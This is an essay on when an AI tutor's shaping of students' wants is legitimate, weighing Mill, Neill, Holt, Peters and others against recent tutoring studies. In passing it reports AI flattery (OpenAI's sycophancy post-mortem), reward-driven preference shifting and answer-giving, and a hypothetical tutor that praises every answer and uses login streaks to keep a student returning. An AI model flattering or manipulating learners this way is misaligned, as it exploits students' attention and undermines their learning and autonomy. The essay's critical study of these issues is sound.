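# AI tutors that change what learners want: where teaching ends and manipulation begins

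## How teaching changes what students want, and what an AI tutor is

An AI tutor is a computer program that helps people learn by setting problems, answering questions, giving hints and commenting on their work. Recent ones run on large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. Many students now use one at school. On 3 November 2026, Google announced that its tutoring feature, Guided Learning, would go to every Google Classroom worldwide (Rojas, 2026, *Google rolls out Guided Learning AI tool to schools worldwide*).

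Teaching has always aimed to change what students want as well as what they know. A literature teacher hopes that some of the class will keep reading after the exam, and most people would think a school had partly failed if its pupils could all analyse a poem but never wanted to read another. An AI tutor may have the same aim. But people worry about software that changes what its users want, because such influence can be manipulation (roughly, influence that works in a wrongful way other than by force). The dispute is over which changes in a learner's wants are legitimate, meaning that they come about in an acceptable way, whether or not the new want is good.

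### Preferences and values

A preference, or "want" in everyday language, is a disposition to choose or rate one thing above another. Preferences are comparative, so a student who likes chemistry may still prefer football on a Friday afternoon. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) count automatic likings and dislikings as preferences, along with reflective ones. By that definition, a boy who reaches for his phone whenever a problem gets hard has a preference, even though he never decided on it.

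A value is a settled form of caring with four parts: a belief, a feeling, a motivation and a sense that all of these are warranted. A student who values history believes that it is worth knowing. A soldier's letter from 1916 moves her, and a careless film about the same war annoys her. When she has a free afternoon near an archive, she sees a reason to go in. She also thinks these responses are right and would not wish the interest away. A classmate may share her belief but none of the rest, as many people do with subjects they dropped at fourteen. Another classmate may spend an hour every evening on a history quiz app but think the hour wasted, in which case he has a strong preference for the app but does not value it.

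### Better means, new skills and new ends

When students seem to want something new, they have often just learned a better way to get what they already wanted. A student who wants to pass an exam finds out that testing herself works better than rereading her notes, so she starts to prefer it. Her goal is still to pass, and she will probably stop testing herself once the exam is over.

A new skill instead adds options. A student who has learned enough French can choose between reading a novel in the original and reading it in translation. A year earlier she had no preference between them, because she could not have read the original. She can gain this new choice and keep all her older wants.

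Sometimes, though, a student comes to want a thing for its own sake. She used to write geometry proofs for the marks, and now she works on one in the holidays, when nobody will mark it. A rough way to distinguish this from the exam case is to take away the old goal and see whether the new want remains.

It is harder to judge whether a change was good when a student comes to want something for its own sake than when she learns a better method or a new skill. If a tutor teaches her a better way to revise, she can check whether it helped her pass, which was already her goal. If she learns a new skill, she loses little beyond the time it took. But if she was indifferent to proofs and comes to care about them, none of her earlier wants can settle whether the change was good. Her present approval of proofs can't settle it either, because the teaching produced that approval, and a successful manipulator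 could point to the same thing.

Some economists would deny that this ever happens. They hold that people's basic wants are stable, and that an apparently new want is always a new route to an old one, such as pleasure or social standing. On this view, the girl with her proofs has merely found another source of satisfaction. Almost any case can be redescribed this way, but models that let wants change fit her behaviour too, so the fit of a stable-wants model does not show that her wants were stable. Even if the economists were right, a tutor that led a student to seek satisfaction in proofs rather than in something else would have changed her life a great deal.

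In practice, a change in a student's skills or behaviour can also change her preferences. Franklin and colleagues point to research in which people on average prefer activities that come easily to them, and to other work in which a new preference follows a new behaviour rather than causing it. A tutor designed only to make a student competent at algebra may therefore also lead her to like it.

### From tutoring systems to language models

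Researchers have built teaching software since the 1960s, and AI tutors since about 1970. Most of the older AI tutors are intelligent tutoring systems, which model what a student knows and adapt tasks, hints and feedback to it. In a typical design for algebra, the designers break the subject into small skills, such as collecting like terms, and the program estimates how likely the student is to have mastered each one. A correct step raises the estimate, an error lowers it, and the program picks the next problem accordingly. People generally write the problems and hints in advance. This limits how such a system can influence a student, since its designers can read everything it can tell her.

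A tutor built on a language model composes its replies as it goes, and the student can ask it about anything. Developers train models by default to do the user's work, Kevin McKee of Google DeepMind told Meltzer (2026) in *Google promises to stop doing students’ homework for them*. That training suits teaching badly, because students have to do the work themselves to learn. *The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) likewise calls models trained this way "natively poor at teaching".

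Companies have so far corrected the habit partly by giving models instructions. When OpenAI gave ChatGPT a tutoring mode in July 2025, it wrote standing instructions for the model to ask guiding questions, give hints and check understanding, rather than retraining it. Teachers and learning scientists helped write them. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) lists "fostering curiosity" among the behaviours the instructions should produce, and fostering curiosity means changing what students want. The company planned to train the behaviour into its main models after learning from student feedback what worked best.

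### Training on a reward

Training, unlike instruction, can give a tutor behaviour that nobody wrote down. It works through a reward, a number that developers train the system to make as large as possible. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's post-mortem on an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, describes the steps. Developers start with a model that has already learned from a large body of text, and train it further on examples of ideal responses. They then have it respond to a prompt, score the responses with one or more reward signals, and adjust the model to make high-scoring kinds of response more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely. They repeat this many times. The adjustment doesn't depend on why a response scored well, so if praise raises the score, the model will praise more.

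The score can come from the people who use the system. Learner feedback is any signal learners give about a tutor, such as ratings, thumbs up or down, time spent, and return visits. OpenAI looks at such signals when it tests a new model on a small share of its users. For its April 2025 update, it also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an additional reward signal in training. Since people cannot rate every response a model writes in training, developers often train a second model to predict the ratings and use its predictions as the reward.

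Such feedback is evidence of what learners prefer. Ratings are stated preferences, while time spent and return visits are revealed preferences, which an observer infers from behavior. Franklin and colleagues find weaknesses in both. People do not always report their preferences honestly, and the wording of a question can sway their answers. Behavior misleads because people do not choose with perfect rationality. Franklin and colleagues also cite a formal result that an observer cannot infer both what a person wants and how well they choose from behavior alone, without some prior assumption about what is good for that person or sensible for them to do. For example, a log of when a student opens a tutoring app at eleven at night does not show whether the student is keen on the subject or bad at putting the phone down.

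Developers can also base the reward on something other than learners' opinions, such as whether the student gets the problem right. But Macina and colleagues point out that if the student can still see the tutor's words during the test, the easiest way to raise the reward is to tell the student the answer. In *PEARL*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a tutor on simulated students, with a reward that combined correctness with a model's judgement of the teaching.

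Developers have made a want, students' curiosity, part of the score that a tutoring system learns to increase. *Learning to Prompt* (Chang, Hogan and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of a language-model tutor with 359 Dutch high-school students, in 656 conversations across 13 subjects, during March and April 2026. The team left the language model unchanged and trained a smaller program to choose one of 20 teaching strategies for each conversation, such as asking the student to explain the topic back to the tutor. Students often skipped the exercises afterwards, which left no test result to learn from, so a second language model read each conversation and marked 14 features as present or absent, including understanding and curiosity. The raw score was a weighted sum, y = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₁₄c₁₄, in which each c is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not, and each weight w reflects how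 closely that feature was associated with learning outcomes, as judged by human labellers. Over the whole trial, the trained program scored about the same as the fixed instructions it was compared with (0.565 against 0.569), so the trial is not evidence that the method makes students more curious.

### Why a tutor cannot leave preferences alone

Much of the work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want, treats people's preferences as fixed. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) argue that this is unrealistic, and that a system whose developers assume fixed preferences may in effect earn reward for shifting them. They do not conclude that developers should forbid AI systems from changing users' preferences, though such a rule would be a natural safeguard against manipulation. One reason is that beneficial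 influence may be the main thing an educational assistant, like a therapy chatbot, has to offer.

They also examined a strict ban on influence, which required the system to let a person's preferences develop exactly as they would have if it had done nothing. In most of their examples, doing nothing was the single best way to meet this requirement, so a tutor under that rule could hardly teach. The baseline is also an odd one for a schoolchild, because teachers, parents and friends would largely shape her preferences even without the software.

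A milder rule might let a tutor supply information and skills without changing a student's goals. This is closer to what many parents would accept from a maths program, but it has two problems. First, students tend to like what they become good at, so teaching a skill can also change what they want. Second, even a tutor that only does what a student asks affects her wants. If it finishes her homework every evening for a year, she gets used to that, and people often come to prefer what they do repeatedly. Developers can choose which influences a tutor has on a student, but any tutor she uses daily will have some.

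### Mina's homework

Mina is 15 and has twelve quadratic equations due in the morning. She has no particular opinion of maths and only wants to finish the equations. Her tutor could treat her in one of three ways.

The tutor could give Mina the answers. She would copy them out and finish in ten minutes, which is what she wanted. Software that does this is easy to find. Education Week (2026) reported in July that when testers posing as children gave their homework to AI Mode, a chatbot feature of Google Search, it answered every question. A Google spokesman objected that the queries in the wider set of tests were contrived and did not reflect how people use Search.

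The tutor could guide her through the work by asking what she would try first, giving a hint when she gets stuck, and holding back the solution. The twelve equations take most of an hour, and Mina is cross for part of it. After some months of this, she may find that she likes the moment when she works out how to solve an equation, and she may start on a harder one that nobody set. Or she may just get better at quadratics and still not care about them.

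Companies increasingly give users her age this kind of guidance by default. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* says that since August 2026 the company has automatically placed users who give their age as 13 to 17, or whom its system estimates to be under 18, in a version of ChatGPT that it describes as built for learning. Such tutors vary in how firmly they keep to guidance. Axios' *ChatGPT's new study mode won't give you the answers* (2025) noted that study mode, at its launch, reminded a student who asked for the answer that working it out was a better way to learn, but let her switch the mode off at any point mid-conversation. Common Sense Media, an advocacy group that tests products for children, found that Google's Guided Learning was also easy to switch out of, and got it to complete homework on request.

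Or the tutor could try to keep her coming back. It praises every answer warmly, good or bad, and counts how many days in a row she has logged in. By the third week the counter is at 19, and Mina does not want to lose it. She opens the app on a Saturday with no homework due, does two easy problems, collects the praise and closes it. She now wants to keep the streak going, which she did not want in September.

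Suppose that by spring Mina is opening her tutor on evenings when she has no homework. She might open the guiding tutor because she wants to keep working on an equation, or the tutor with the streak because her counter has reached 140. The company's record of her visits could be the same in either case.

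## The view that a tutor should serve the wants a learner already has

One response to Mina's case is that neither the guiding tutor nor the one with the streak should have given her a new want. She asked for help with twelve equations, and a tutor that respects her will help with those and leave her tastes alone. Any tutor she uses daily will affect what she likes, so the rule has to be about what the tutor aims to do. People who hold this view can accept a tutor that teaches algebra so well that Mina comes to enjoy it. They would object if its designers had made her enjoyment a target, as the team behind the Dutch trial did with curiosity.

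### Mill on adults

The best-known argument for leaving people's aims alone comes from the English philosopher John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859). Mill argued that an adult should have the last word on her own good because she cares about it more than almost anyone else does and knows far more about her own feelings and circumstances. Anyone who overrules her has to rely on general ideas about what is good for people, and Mill thought that even a correct idea was as likely as not to be misapplied in a particular case. An AI tutor is in much the same position. After six months of practice sessions, it may predict a learner's next algebra mistake better than he can, but it has no comparable record of why he wants to learn algebra.

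Mill was arguing against compulsion, though, and he wanted people to share their opinions. They may advise a person, and even press their advice on him, as long as he remains "the final judge". Another passage of *On Liberty* describes a man about to cross a bridge that may be unsafe. Unless he is certain to fall, bystanders should warn him and let him choose. A tutor that followed Mill could therefore tell an adult that statistics would be more useful to her than the calculus she asked for, and then teach her calculus. It could not make the calculus lessons dull to steer her towards statistics, because then the choice would no longer be hers.

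Mill limited the argument to adults, and he made an exception for children in his example of the unsafe bridge. *John Stuart Mill on Freedom, Education, and Social Reform* finds a conflict between freedom and control in his work and advises caution in drawing lessons for education from it. Anyone who wants to extend the view to schoolchildren needs other arguments.

### Neill and Holt on children

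Two twentieth-century reformers held that children, too, should choose what they learn. A. S. Neill (1960), in *The Idea of Summerhill*, described the Suffolk boarding school he had started in 1921 to make the school fit the child. Lessons were optional. Pupils who came from other schools usually vowed not to attend them and took three months on average to start, and one girl from a convent stayed away for three years. The whole school, about 45 pupils and the staff, voted on the rules, and a six-year-old's vote counted as much as Neill's.

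Neill waited for his pupils to want to learn something and did not try to create the want himself. Winifred, 13, arrived hating every subject and had a few weeks of fun before she got bored and asked him to teach her something. He asked what she wanted to learn. She said she didn't know, and he said he didn't either and left. Months later she told him she was going to pass the college entrance exams and wanted lessons. She worked every morning, although she confided that the subjects did not interest her much.

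These are a founder's stories about his own school. He included some failures, such as a 15-year-old Swedish girl who found nothing that interested her in a year there. He explained that she had come too late, but he could have said that of almost any older pupil who failed. His pupils came from families who could pay, and by his own account the successes all had good homes. Summerhill also influenced its pupils more than Neill's theory allowed. He wrote that he had renounced all suggestion, yet he gave many of the children private talks to help them adapt to freedom.

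In *The Right to Control One's Learning*, the American writer John Holt (1974) argued that the freedom to learn is a right more basic than freedom of speech, because someone who decides what you will be curious about controls what you think about. By his standard, a tutor may answer a girl's questions about volcanoes, even if the answers lead her to ask twenty more, but a company may not decide that she ought to be curious about volcanoes. Holt objected to forcing children, but he thought parents could still tell a child what they hoped for, and he expected most children to care about that.

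Currie-Knight (2023), in *I Want Them to Have the Right*, finds seven arguments in Holt's books for letting learners choose what to learn. Three concern how little adults know. Holt argues that experts disagree about what every child needs and tend to recommend their own subjects, that nobody can tell which knowledge will matter in twenty years, and that different children will lead different lives. The other arguments appeal to children's rights, to the claim that people learn best what interests them, and to the possibility of a different kind of school. Currie-Knight grants that most of the seven have obvious replies when taken alone. For example, even if experts cannot agree on the right knowledge, a society may benefit when everyone knows some of the same things.

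Holt claimed that a child knows better than anyone else what he wants to know now. He conceded that a child may not know what he will need in ten years, but added that no one else does either. His argument about the future therefore depends on adults' ignorance, and adults can predict some needs better than others. They can be fairly confident that a child who never learns to read will regret it, and Holt himself allowed that reading might be the one thing everybody needs.

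### One tutor for millions

Mill also worried about who would do the shaping. He wanted the law to require an education for every child, but did not want the state to provide most of it. He called a general state education "a mere contrivance for moulding people to be exactly like one another", and thought state schools should exist, if at all, as one experiment among many competing ones. He was writing about governments, but a company that puts one tutor into classrooms worldwide, as Google is doing, can have the same effect. A teacher with a passion for the Tudors affects perhaps thirty children a year, and other teachers have other passions. When a company changes what it rewards in its tutor, it influences students in many countries in the same way at once. A tutor that takes its aims from each learner is less likely to make learners alike, because their aims already differ.

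Serving learners' wants also gives them some say in their teaching. At Summerhill's school meetings, pupils outvoted Neill often enough for him to remark on it. A student with a commercial tutor has no such meeting, and she cannot easily leave the tutor if her school chose it, so rating it may be her only way to influence how it teaches. If developers disregard low ratings on the grounds that students are poor judges of teaching, she loses that influence. Citizens can vote whether or not they understand economics, and this argument similarly keeps some force even if ratings turn out to be a poor guide to learning.

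But ratings differ from the votes at Summerhill, where pupils voted on rules they could read and argue about. A student who clicks thumbs-up under a worked solution probably means that it helped her that evening. Developers who use the click as a reward treat it as a vote for more worked solutions, for her and for everyone else. The argument from accountability therefore supports asking students how they want to be taught more than it supports training a tutor on their clicks.

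### The learner as a consumer

The philosopher Agnes Callard describes a similar way of thinking about university students, which she calls the consumer model. Students shop for courses and review them afterwards, and many go into debt to pay for them, so it seems reasonable for them to want their money's worth. Callard's ideal consumer knows her own needs, finds out what is on sale, and buys only when she is fairly sure the product fits. She is satisfied afterwards because she got what she expected.

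Callard objects that students cannot be good consumers in this sense, because they go to university partly to find out what there is to want. Someone who has never studied art history can say only vaguely what she hopes to get from it. Part of her lecturer's job is to help her form a want or strengthen a weak one, and he would neglect this if he tried only to meet the expectations she had on the first day. Likewise, a tutor that served only Mina's present wants could teach her as much maths as she asked for, but she is unlikely to ask for a proof because she has never met one she liked.

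Defenders of the model can reply that people often buy things they do not yet understand, and manage well enough. A man who has never done karate can read about the local club, go to two classes and stop if he hates them. Holt, as Currie-Knight reports, took language, typing and karate schools as examples of what all schools could be, since each decides what it teaches and students decide whether to go. Mill offers a reason to trust this arrangement, which is that a person's voluntary choice is evidence that he finds a thing desirable, or at least bearable. As long as he is free to leave, his staying is further evidence.

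This reply works best when a short trial gives a fair sample. The first three weeks of French may be mostly verb tables, and a student who quits then has learned that she dislikes verb tables, but little about whether she would have enjoyed French novels. A trial can also change the person who is judging it. Mina is free to drop her streak at 140 days, but she stays because the app has made her want to keep it. Mill argued that once a man sells himself into slavery, we can no longer presume that his position is good for him, since he no longer stays by choice. A day counter is far less serious than slavery, but it also makes staying weaker evidence that the lessons are good, because it gives Mina a reason to stay unrelated to their quality. The right to leave protects learners much better when a tutor doesn't use devices like the day counter.

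### An electrician and Mina

Suppose a 45-year-old electrician has moved to another state and cannot work there until he passes its licensing exam, which is in six weeks. He only wants to pass. He is close to Callard's ideal consumer, because he knows what he wants and can check whether he got it. A tutor that tried to awaken a love of electrical theory in him would take up evenings he needs for exam preparation, even if he might have thanked it a year later. The tutor should still make him practise, including on the questions he dislikes, since he will sit the exam alone. If he asks for an answer, it can remind him that he won't have help in the exam and then give him the answer.

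The view has a limit even in this case, because the licence exists to protect the people whose houses he will wire, and Mill's argument covers only choices that mainly affect the person who makes them. If the tutor helped him pass by drilling the most likely questions while he still had a weak grasp of earthing, his customers would be at risk.

Winifred also wanted only to pass an exam, and at 13 she was far younger than the electrician. Neill seems right to have taught her what she asked for, without trying to make her love the subjects, for much the same reason. So the view is strong when a learner has a settled aim and can tell whether she has reached it, which does not depend entirely on age.

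Mina wants to finish her equations tonight, and a tutor that gives her the answers fully satisfies that want. A defender of the view may say that the tutor should also consider her other present wants. She probably wants to pass in June, and guidance would serve that better than copying. This reply justifies much of what the guiding tutor does. But someone then has to decide that passing in June matters more than finishing tonight, when Mina has just indicated the opposite. The tutor also can't tell from her present wants whether it should try to interest her in maths for its own sake.

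Neill and Holt do not help much here either. They wanted children to be free to refuse the work, and Neill thought it absurd to make a future dressmaker study quadratic equations. Mina does not have that freedom. Her school set the equations, which is part of why she wants to be rid of them. If a tutor does her homework for her, she misses the practice and still has to go to the lessons.

### How doing as a student asks can change her

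Even a tutor that only does what it is told can change what a student wants. Neill thought that adults who rush to show a boy how his new engine works rob him of the joy of finding out and teach him that he must depend on help. A student whose tutor always answers at once may likewise stop wanting to try first.

General-purpose chatbots tend to answer at once. *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) examines 14,637 responses that GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, gave to 203 students on an introductory AI course at an American university in 2024 and 2025. The students could use the model for seven programming assignments, and its only standing instruction was to be a helpful assistant. The paper sorts the responses into five levels by how much of the work they left to the student.

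| Level | What the response does | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Gives no real help with the task | 2.2% |
| Prompting | Asks the student to reason or try first | 2.0% |
| Hinting | Points to a relevant idea or to where an error lies | 0.3% |
| Explaining | Explains an approach that the student must still apply | 40.3% |
| Solving | Gives a complete solution, ready to use | 55.2% |

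GPT-4o-mini also sorted the responses. Two of the researchers coded 300 of them by hand as a check, and its labels matched theirs about three-quarters of the time. Most of its errors were full solutions marked as explanations, so the true share of solutions is probably higher than 55%.

The students' next messages give little reason to think that full solutions made them want more solutions. The next message was a request for the model to write something 30% of the time after a full solution and 19% of the time after an explanation. But this gap may arise because students who ask for code tend to get code and then ask for more of it. Among students who had just asked the model to write something, the next message was another such request 48.0% of the time after a solution and 47.2% after an explanation. However, comparing one message with the next could easily miss a habit that built up over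 a term.

The students sat three exams without the model. For each exam, Lee and colleagues first predicted scores from students' earlier marks and the number of messages of each kind they had sent, which together accounted for between 12% and 30% of the variation in scores. Adding the average level of help each student had received accounted for only one or two percentage points more, which could be due to chance on every exam. Students with fuller help did slightly better than predicted on the first two exams and slightly worse on the third. These results don't show that hints and solutions teach equally well, because hardly any student got many hints, which left little to compare, and the researchers did not assign students to different levels of help.

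It remains plausible that a compliant tutor changes what students want, but this study does not show it. A defender of the view can add that a student who asks for the answer forty times is responsible for the habit she develops. That seems fair to the electrician, who knew what he was preparing for and could have asked for hints. It is less fair to a 15-year-old who types in an equation without saying what kind of help she wants, because the developers' choice of default then determines whether she gets a hint or a solution.

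## The view that those who know better may shape a learner's wants

Mina has never liked a proof, so she is badly placed to judge whether proofs are worth liking. A maths teacher with twenty years' experience is better placed. On a second view of legitimate change, someone like the teacher may therefore try to change what a child wants. Even Mill conceded part of this. In a passage on government that Gerald Dworkin quotes in *Paternalism*, Mill wrote that "the uncultivated cannot be competent judges of cultivation" and added that the people who most need to become wiser usually want it least.

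### Paternalism and the exception for children

Dworkin's later entry *Paternalism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out three conditions. One person acts paternalistically towards another if she interferes with his liberty or autonomy, without his consent, and only because she believes it will be good for him. A tutor that refuses to show Mina a worked solution, in order to improve her maths, probably meets all three. One could reply that the tutor has not interfered with her liberty, since she can look the solution up elsewhere.

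Much of what changes children's wants falls outside this definition. A teacher who reads a poem so well that the class asks for another hasn't interfered with anyone. The tutor with the streak also falls outside it, because its company counts the days to bring Mina back, whether or not the counting does her any good. Its designers therefore can't defend it with the arguments people use for strict parents.

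Paternalism has a soft and a hard form. *Paternalism* (Arneson, 1998) defines soft paternalism as allowing interference only when a person's choice was not substantially voluntary. In Mill's example of a man about to cross an unsafe bridge, a soft paternalist may hold him back to find out whether he knows of the danger, but must let him cross if he knows and still wants to. A hard paternalist may sometimes stop him even then. The tutor that reminded the electrician he would sit his exam alone, and then gave him the answer, acted within soft paternalism. If it had kept refusing, it would have needed hard paternalism to justify the refusal.

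Dworkin also separates interference with a person's means from interference with her ends. A tutor that holds back answers so that Mina will pass in June interferes with her means, while one that tries to make her care about proofs interferes with her ends. Anyone who holds the view in this section has to justify interference with ends, which is harder.

Children are the standard exception to arguments against paternalism. Dworkin explains in an early essay that they lack some of the emotional and intellectual capacities needed for fully rational decisions. They find it very hard to put off a pleasure, for example, and some of the harm they risk is permanent. Parents may therefore restrict a child's freedom, and often have a duty to. But Dworkin sees a limit to this authority, because a parent who overrules a child is making a kind of wager that the child will later see that the parent was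 right.

This argument applies better to a six-year-old than to Mina. At 15, she can understand why practice matters and still not do any at ten in the evening, so the argument supports some firmness about her homework. But it shows only that her refusal isn't decisive, not which wants her teachers should encourage.

### Peters, Aristotle and Brighouse on what to aim at

The British philosopher R. S. Peters led philosophy of education at London's Institute of Education from 1962. John and Patricia White (2022), who were his colleagues there, write in *Richard Peters and his legacy* that he thought of education as initiation, in which people already skilled in worthwhile activities bring newcomers into them. He compared children to barbarians outside the gates of a citadel. Teachers have to get them inside in a way that makes them understand and love what they find there.

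According to *A Critique of R. S. Peters' Justification of "Education"*, a thesis on his work, Peters thought that an educated person must have a good deal of knowledge and a broad understanding, and must also pursue her main activities not only for what they bring her. By this standard, a school that made Mina competent at algebra but left her seeing it only as a way to pass exams would have only partly educated her.

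Peters then had to say which activities are worthwhile. He chose science, philosophy and literature, among others, and left out games and physical pleasures. To defend the choice, he imagined someone who asks why she should pursue poetry rather than bingo. If she asks seriously, she wants good reasons, and to find them she has to look into her situation and the facts that bear on it. Peters held that the theoretical subjects are developed ways of doing this, and he concluded that by asking, she is already committed to them.

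John White objected that she has committed herself to very little. She wants a true answer to one question, but that doesn't mean she wants to spend years on theoretical inquiry, and if she really doubts the worth of such inquiry, she is by definition not committed to it. This seems right. Mina can wonder whether quadratics are worth her evening without having a hidden devotion to mathematics. The Canadian philosopher W. H. Dray objected more broadly that people can talk sensibly about education without meaning what Peters meant by it. He hinted that Peters had based his concept on his own view of what people ought to become. If so, a tutor's designers can't work out what students should love from the definition of education, and need an argument about which things are good.

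Aristotle thought that people become just by doing just acts, much as they become builders by building, and that this practice trains their feelings as well as their conduct. In his view, a good upbringing makes people "find enjoyment or pain in the right things", in the translation used by Vigani in *Habituation into Virtue and the Alleged Paradox of Moral Education*. He also distinguished a person who acts well gladly from one who acts well against her own inclinations. If two students handed in the same homework, but one had enjoyed it and the other had forced herself through it, an Aristotelian teacher would think the second still had something to learn.

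On this account, the guiding tutor could have been training Mina's tastes over those months. But Aristotle was writing about courage, justice and self-control, which nearly everyone agrees children should acquire. A taste for algebra needs a separate defence, and more recent examples don't supply one. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, point out that many institutions shape wants on purpose, as when schools foster tolerance or health services try to reduce the wish to smoke. In the health cases, though, addiction or misinformation has distorted the want, and nothing similar explains Mina's indifference to quadratics.

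The philosopher of education Harry Brighouse thinks schools should aim at a flourishing life, which must contain things worth having and must feel to the person like her own. So a school need not treat every want as equally good, but it has to watch how the child responds. A girl whose teachers push her into mathematics for ten years, and who never takes to it, is not flourishing, even though the subject is worthwhile. Brighouse also wants schools to prepare children for life outside work by introducing them to things like music and sport that they may enjoy for decades. A tutor that followed him would show Mina a few good proofs to see whether any caught her interest, and would still teach her the algebra if none did.

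### Peters's paradox of moral education

If adults form a child's tastes before she can judge them, it is puzzling how she comes to judge for herself. Peters wrote that children must "enter the palace of Reason through the courtyard of Habit and Tradition". Philosophers call this puzzle the paradox of moral education, although Harðarson (2021) points out in *The Paradox of Moral Education and Locke's Second Perfection* that it contains no logical contradiction. Nobody doubts that training a child did not choose can produce an adult who thinks independently, but it is difficult to explain how.

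Peters answered that habit is necessary but not enough. *R.S. Peters' Comprehensive Theory of Moral Education* (Cuypers, 2014) reconstructs his argument. A small child cannot yet see the point of a moral rule, so adults have to back it with praise and blame. She has to learn what following a rule is before she can ask whether a rule is good. A principle such as fairness also means little to a child who has never had to take turns. Adults depend on habit too, since nobody could reason about every small decision in a day.

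But habits that rest on reward may fade when the reward stops, and they don't guide the child in new situations. She also needs to grasp principles, which adults can't drill into her the way they can good manners. A teacher has to present one case after another until the child sees what they have in common.

Harðarson finds a fuller answer in John Locke, who wrote on education in the 1690s. Locke thought that people are free when they can put off acting on a desire long enough to examine it, and that children learn to do this when adults make them practise. He recommended mathematics for anyone with the time to study it, "not so much to make them Mathematicians, as to make them reasonable Creatures". He also told parents to instil a love of praise by every means they could think of, which is uncomfortably close to the tutor with the streak. But Locke meant the love of praise as a foundation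 on which parents could later teach true principles.

Locke's account suggests asking what a habit leaves a child able to do. If Mina gets used to trying a problem before she asks for help, she is practising the pause he had in mind. A habit of opening an app before midnight to keep a counter from resetting would train her to give in to an urge.

Vigani thinks there was never a paradox, because the puzzle assumes that habits are mindless. She argues that learning to say "please" and "thank you" can encourage a child to reflect even while the habit is forming. Locke thought that children understand reasoning almost as early as they understand speech. If they are right, Peters underestimated small children, and adults can give reasons alongside the training from very early on. Even if they are wrong, his case for training without reasons does not cover a 15-year-old. A tutor that holds back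 a solution from Mina can and should tell her why. Building up her habits while keeping the reasons from her would be closer to indoctrination.

### Mill's test

Peters could not prove that poetry is better than bingo, but Mill had already proposed a way to compare such pleasures in *Utilitarianism* (1861). He would ask people who know both pleasures, are equally able to enjoy each, and set aside any feeling of moral duty. If all or almost all of them prefer one, it is the more desirable pleasure. If they would also keep it when it brought more discontent, and would not give it up for any amount of the other, it is so much better in quality that quantity hardly matters. When they disagree, the majority's decision is final.

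To apply the test to Mina, we would look for people who have both spent evenings on equations for their own sake and kept up long streaks on an app. Mill thought it beyond question that people who know both kinds of life prefer the one that uses their higher faculties. He thought a fool who disagreed did so because he knew only one side.

Critics have found Mill too confident. In *Recent Critics of Mill's Qualitative Hedonism*, Saunders discusses two of them, Michael Hauskeller and Kristin Schaupp, who object that most people would not give up chocolate or sex for any amount of reading or opera. Saunders replies that Mill never had to show that they would. Mill's opponents already believed that some pleasures are nobler than others, and he wanted to show that a utilitarian could agree. This is a good defence of Mill, but it makes him less useful to a school that wants to know whether proofs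 are better than quiz apps, because he offers a procedure for deciding but no results.

Saunders also argues that the judges' preference is evidence that a pleasure is better, not what makes it better. There are two reasons to think this evidence is weaker than Mill supposed.

One problem is that the judges were changed by what they are judging. Hardly anyone enjoys proofs at first, and the people who enjoy them now have usually had years of training. The training may have taught them to notice something good that beginners miss, as a musician hears a key change that others don't. Or it may only have given them a taste for proofs, as the app gave Mina a taste for her streak. Their preference would look the same in both cases. The training may also have dulled their enjoyment of simpler things, in which case they no longer meet Mill's requirement that judges be equally capable of enjoying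 both.

Mill's defenders can answer that almost everything people learn about value changes them, and that nobody dismisses a wine taster's opinion because she has drunk a lot of wine. This is a fair point, but it has limits. Judges are more credible if they can point to what they like and get a newcomer to see it. A mathematician can often show a student why one proof is more elegant than another, while someone with a 140-day streak can point to little beyond its length. But this is only a partial check, because people can also talk a newcomer into a taste.

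The other weakness is that nobody asks those who dropped out. Suppose 100 students start a demanding maths course and 30 finish, of whom 27 are glad they did. A survey of the finishers would show 90% approval. But if only 14 of the 70 who left wish they had stayed, just 41 of the original 100 favour continuing. Mina might turn out to be one of the leavers, who know the subject less well than the finishers do but are the only people who know what it is like to try it and not take to it.

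Mill noticed that some people begin with high enthusiasms and later sink into lower pleasures, but he denied that they had freely preferred the lower kind. The capacity for nobler feelings is "a very tender plant", he wrote, and in most people it dies for lack of time, opportunity or suitable company. This is surely true of some people. A woman who stops reading novels when she starts working nights may still prefer them but lack the time. But if we assume that everyone who ends up preferring the lower pleasure has lost the ability to judge, no result could count against the higher one. A fair version of the test would follow a whole class from the first day and ask those who left why they did.

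So the test is some evidence that proofs are worth showing to Mina, since many people who know them well would be sorry to lose them. It is much weaker evidence that she in particular would be better off if somebody made her like proofs.

### Liberal limits on shaping a child

Most liberal philosophers accept that adults have to shape children, but disagree about how far they may go. Joel Feinberg, an American legal philosopher, proposed the best-known limit in a 1980 essay. He argued that some of a child's rights are held in trust for her until she is old enough to use them. A six-year-old cannot yet use a right to choose her career or her religion, but adults can violate it in advance by closing off the choice before she is old enough to make it. Feinberg concluded that she has a right to an open future, and that adults should raise her with as many options as they can.

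This limit leaves room for much shaping. Many careers require algebra, so Mina's tutor may press her to practise and try to interest her in it. It would go too far if it fed an interest in maths so single-mindedly that she gave up everything else at 15. Critics of Feinberg reply that nobody can keep every option open, because practising the violin takes time away from swimming. They add that a child who has sampled forty activities may have less to choose from than one who knows three well. Feinberg granted that no upbringing is neutral. He advised parents to work with a child's existing tendencies and expected the child to take a growing part in forming herself.

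Amy Gutmann, an American political theorist, set out a different limit in the same year. She argued that paternalism towards children must secure what they will need whatever way of life they later adopt, including an education that lets them choose between ways of life and take part in democratic politics. In 1972 the US Supreme Court had allowed Amish parents in Wisconsin to take their children out of school at about 14. Gutmann denied that parents' religious freedom gave them such control over their children's schooling.

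By her standard, a tutor may insist that Mina learn the maths she needs to follow an argument about taxes or keep a range of careers open, even if she doesn't enjoy it. The tutor has no comparable justification for making her love maths, since people can vote and choose a career without loving it. The justification for insisting depends on what a child cannot yet do for herself, so it weakens as she learns to do it.

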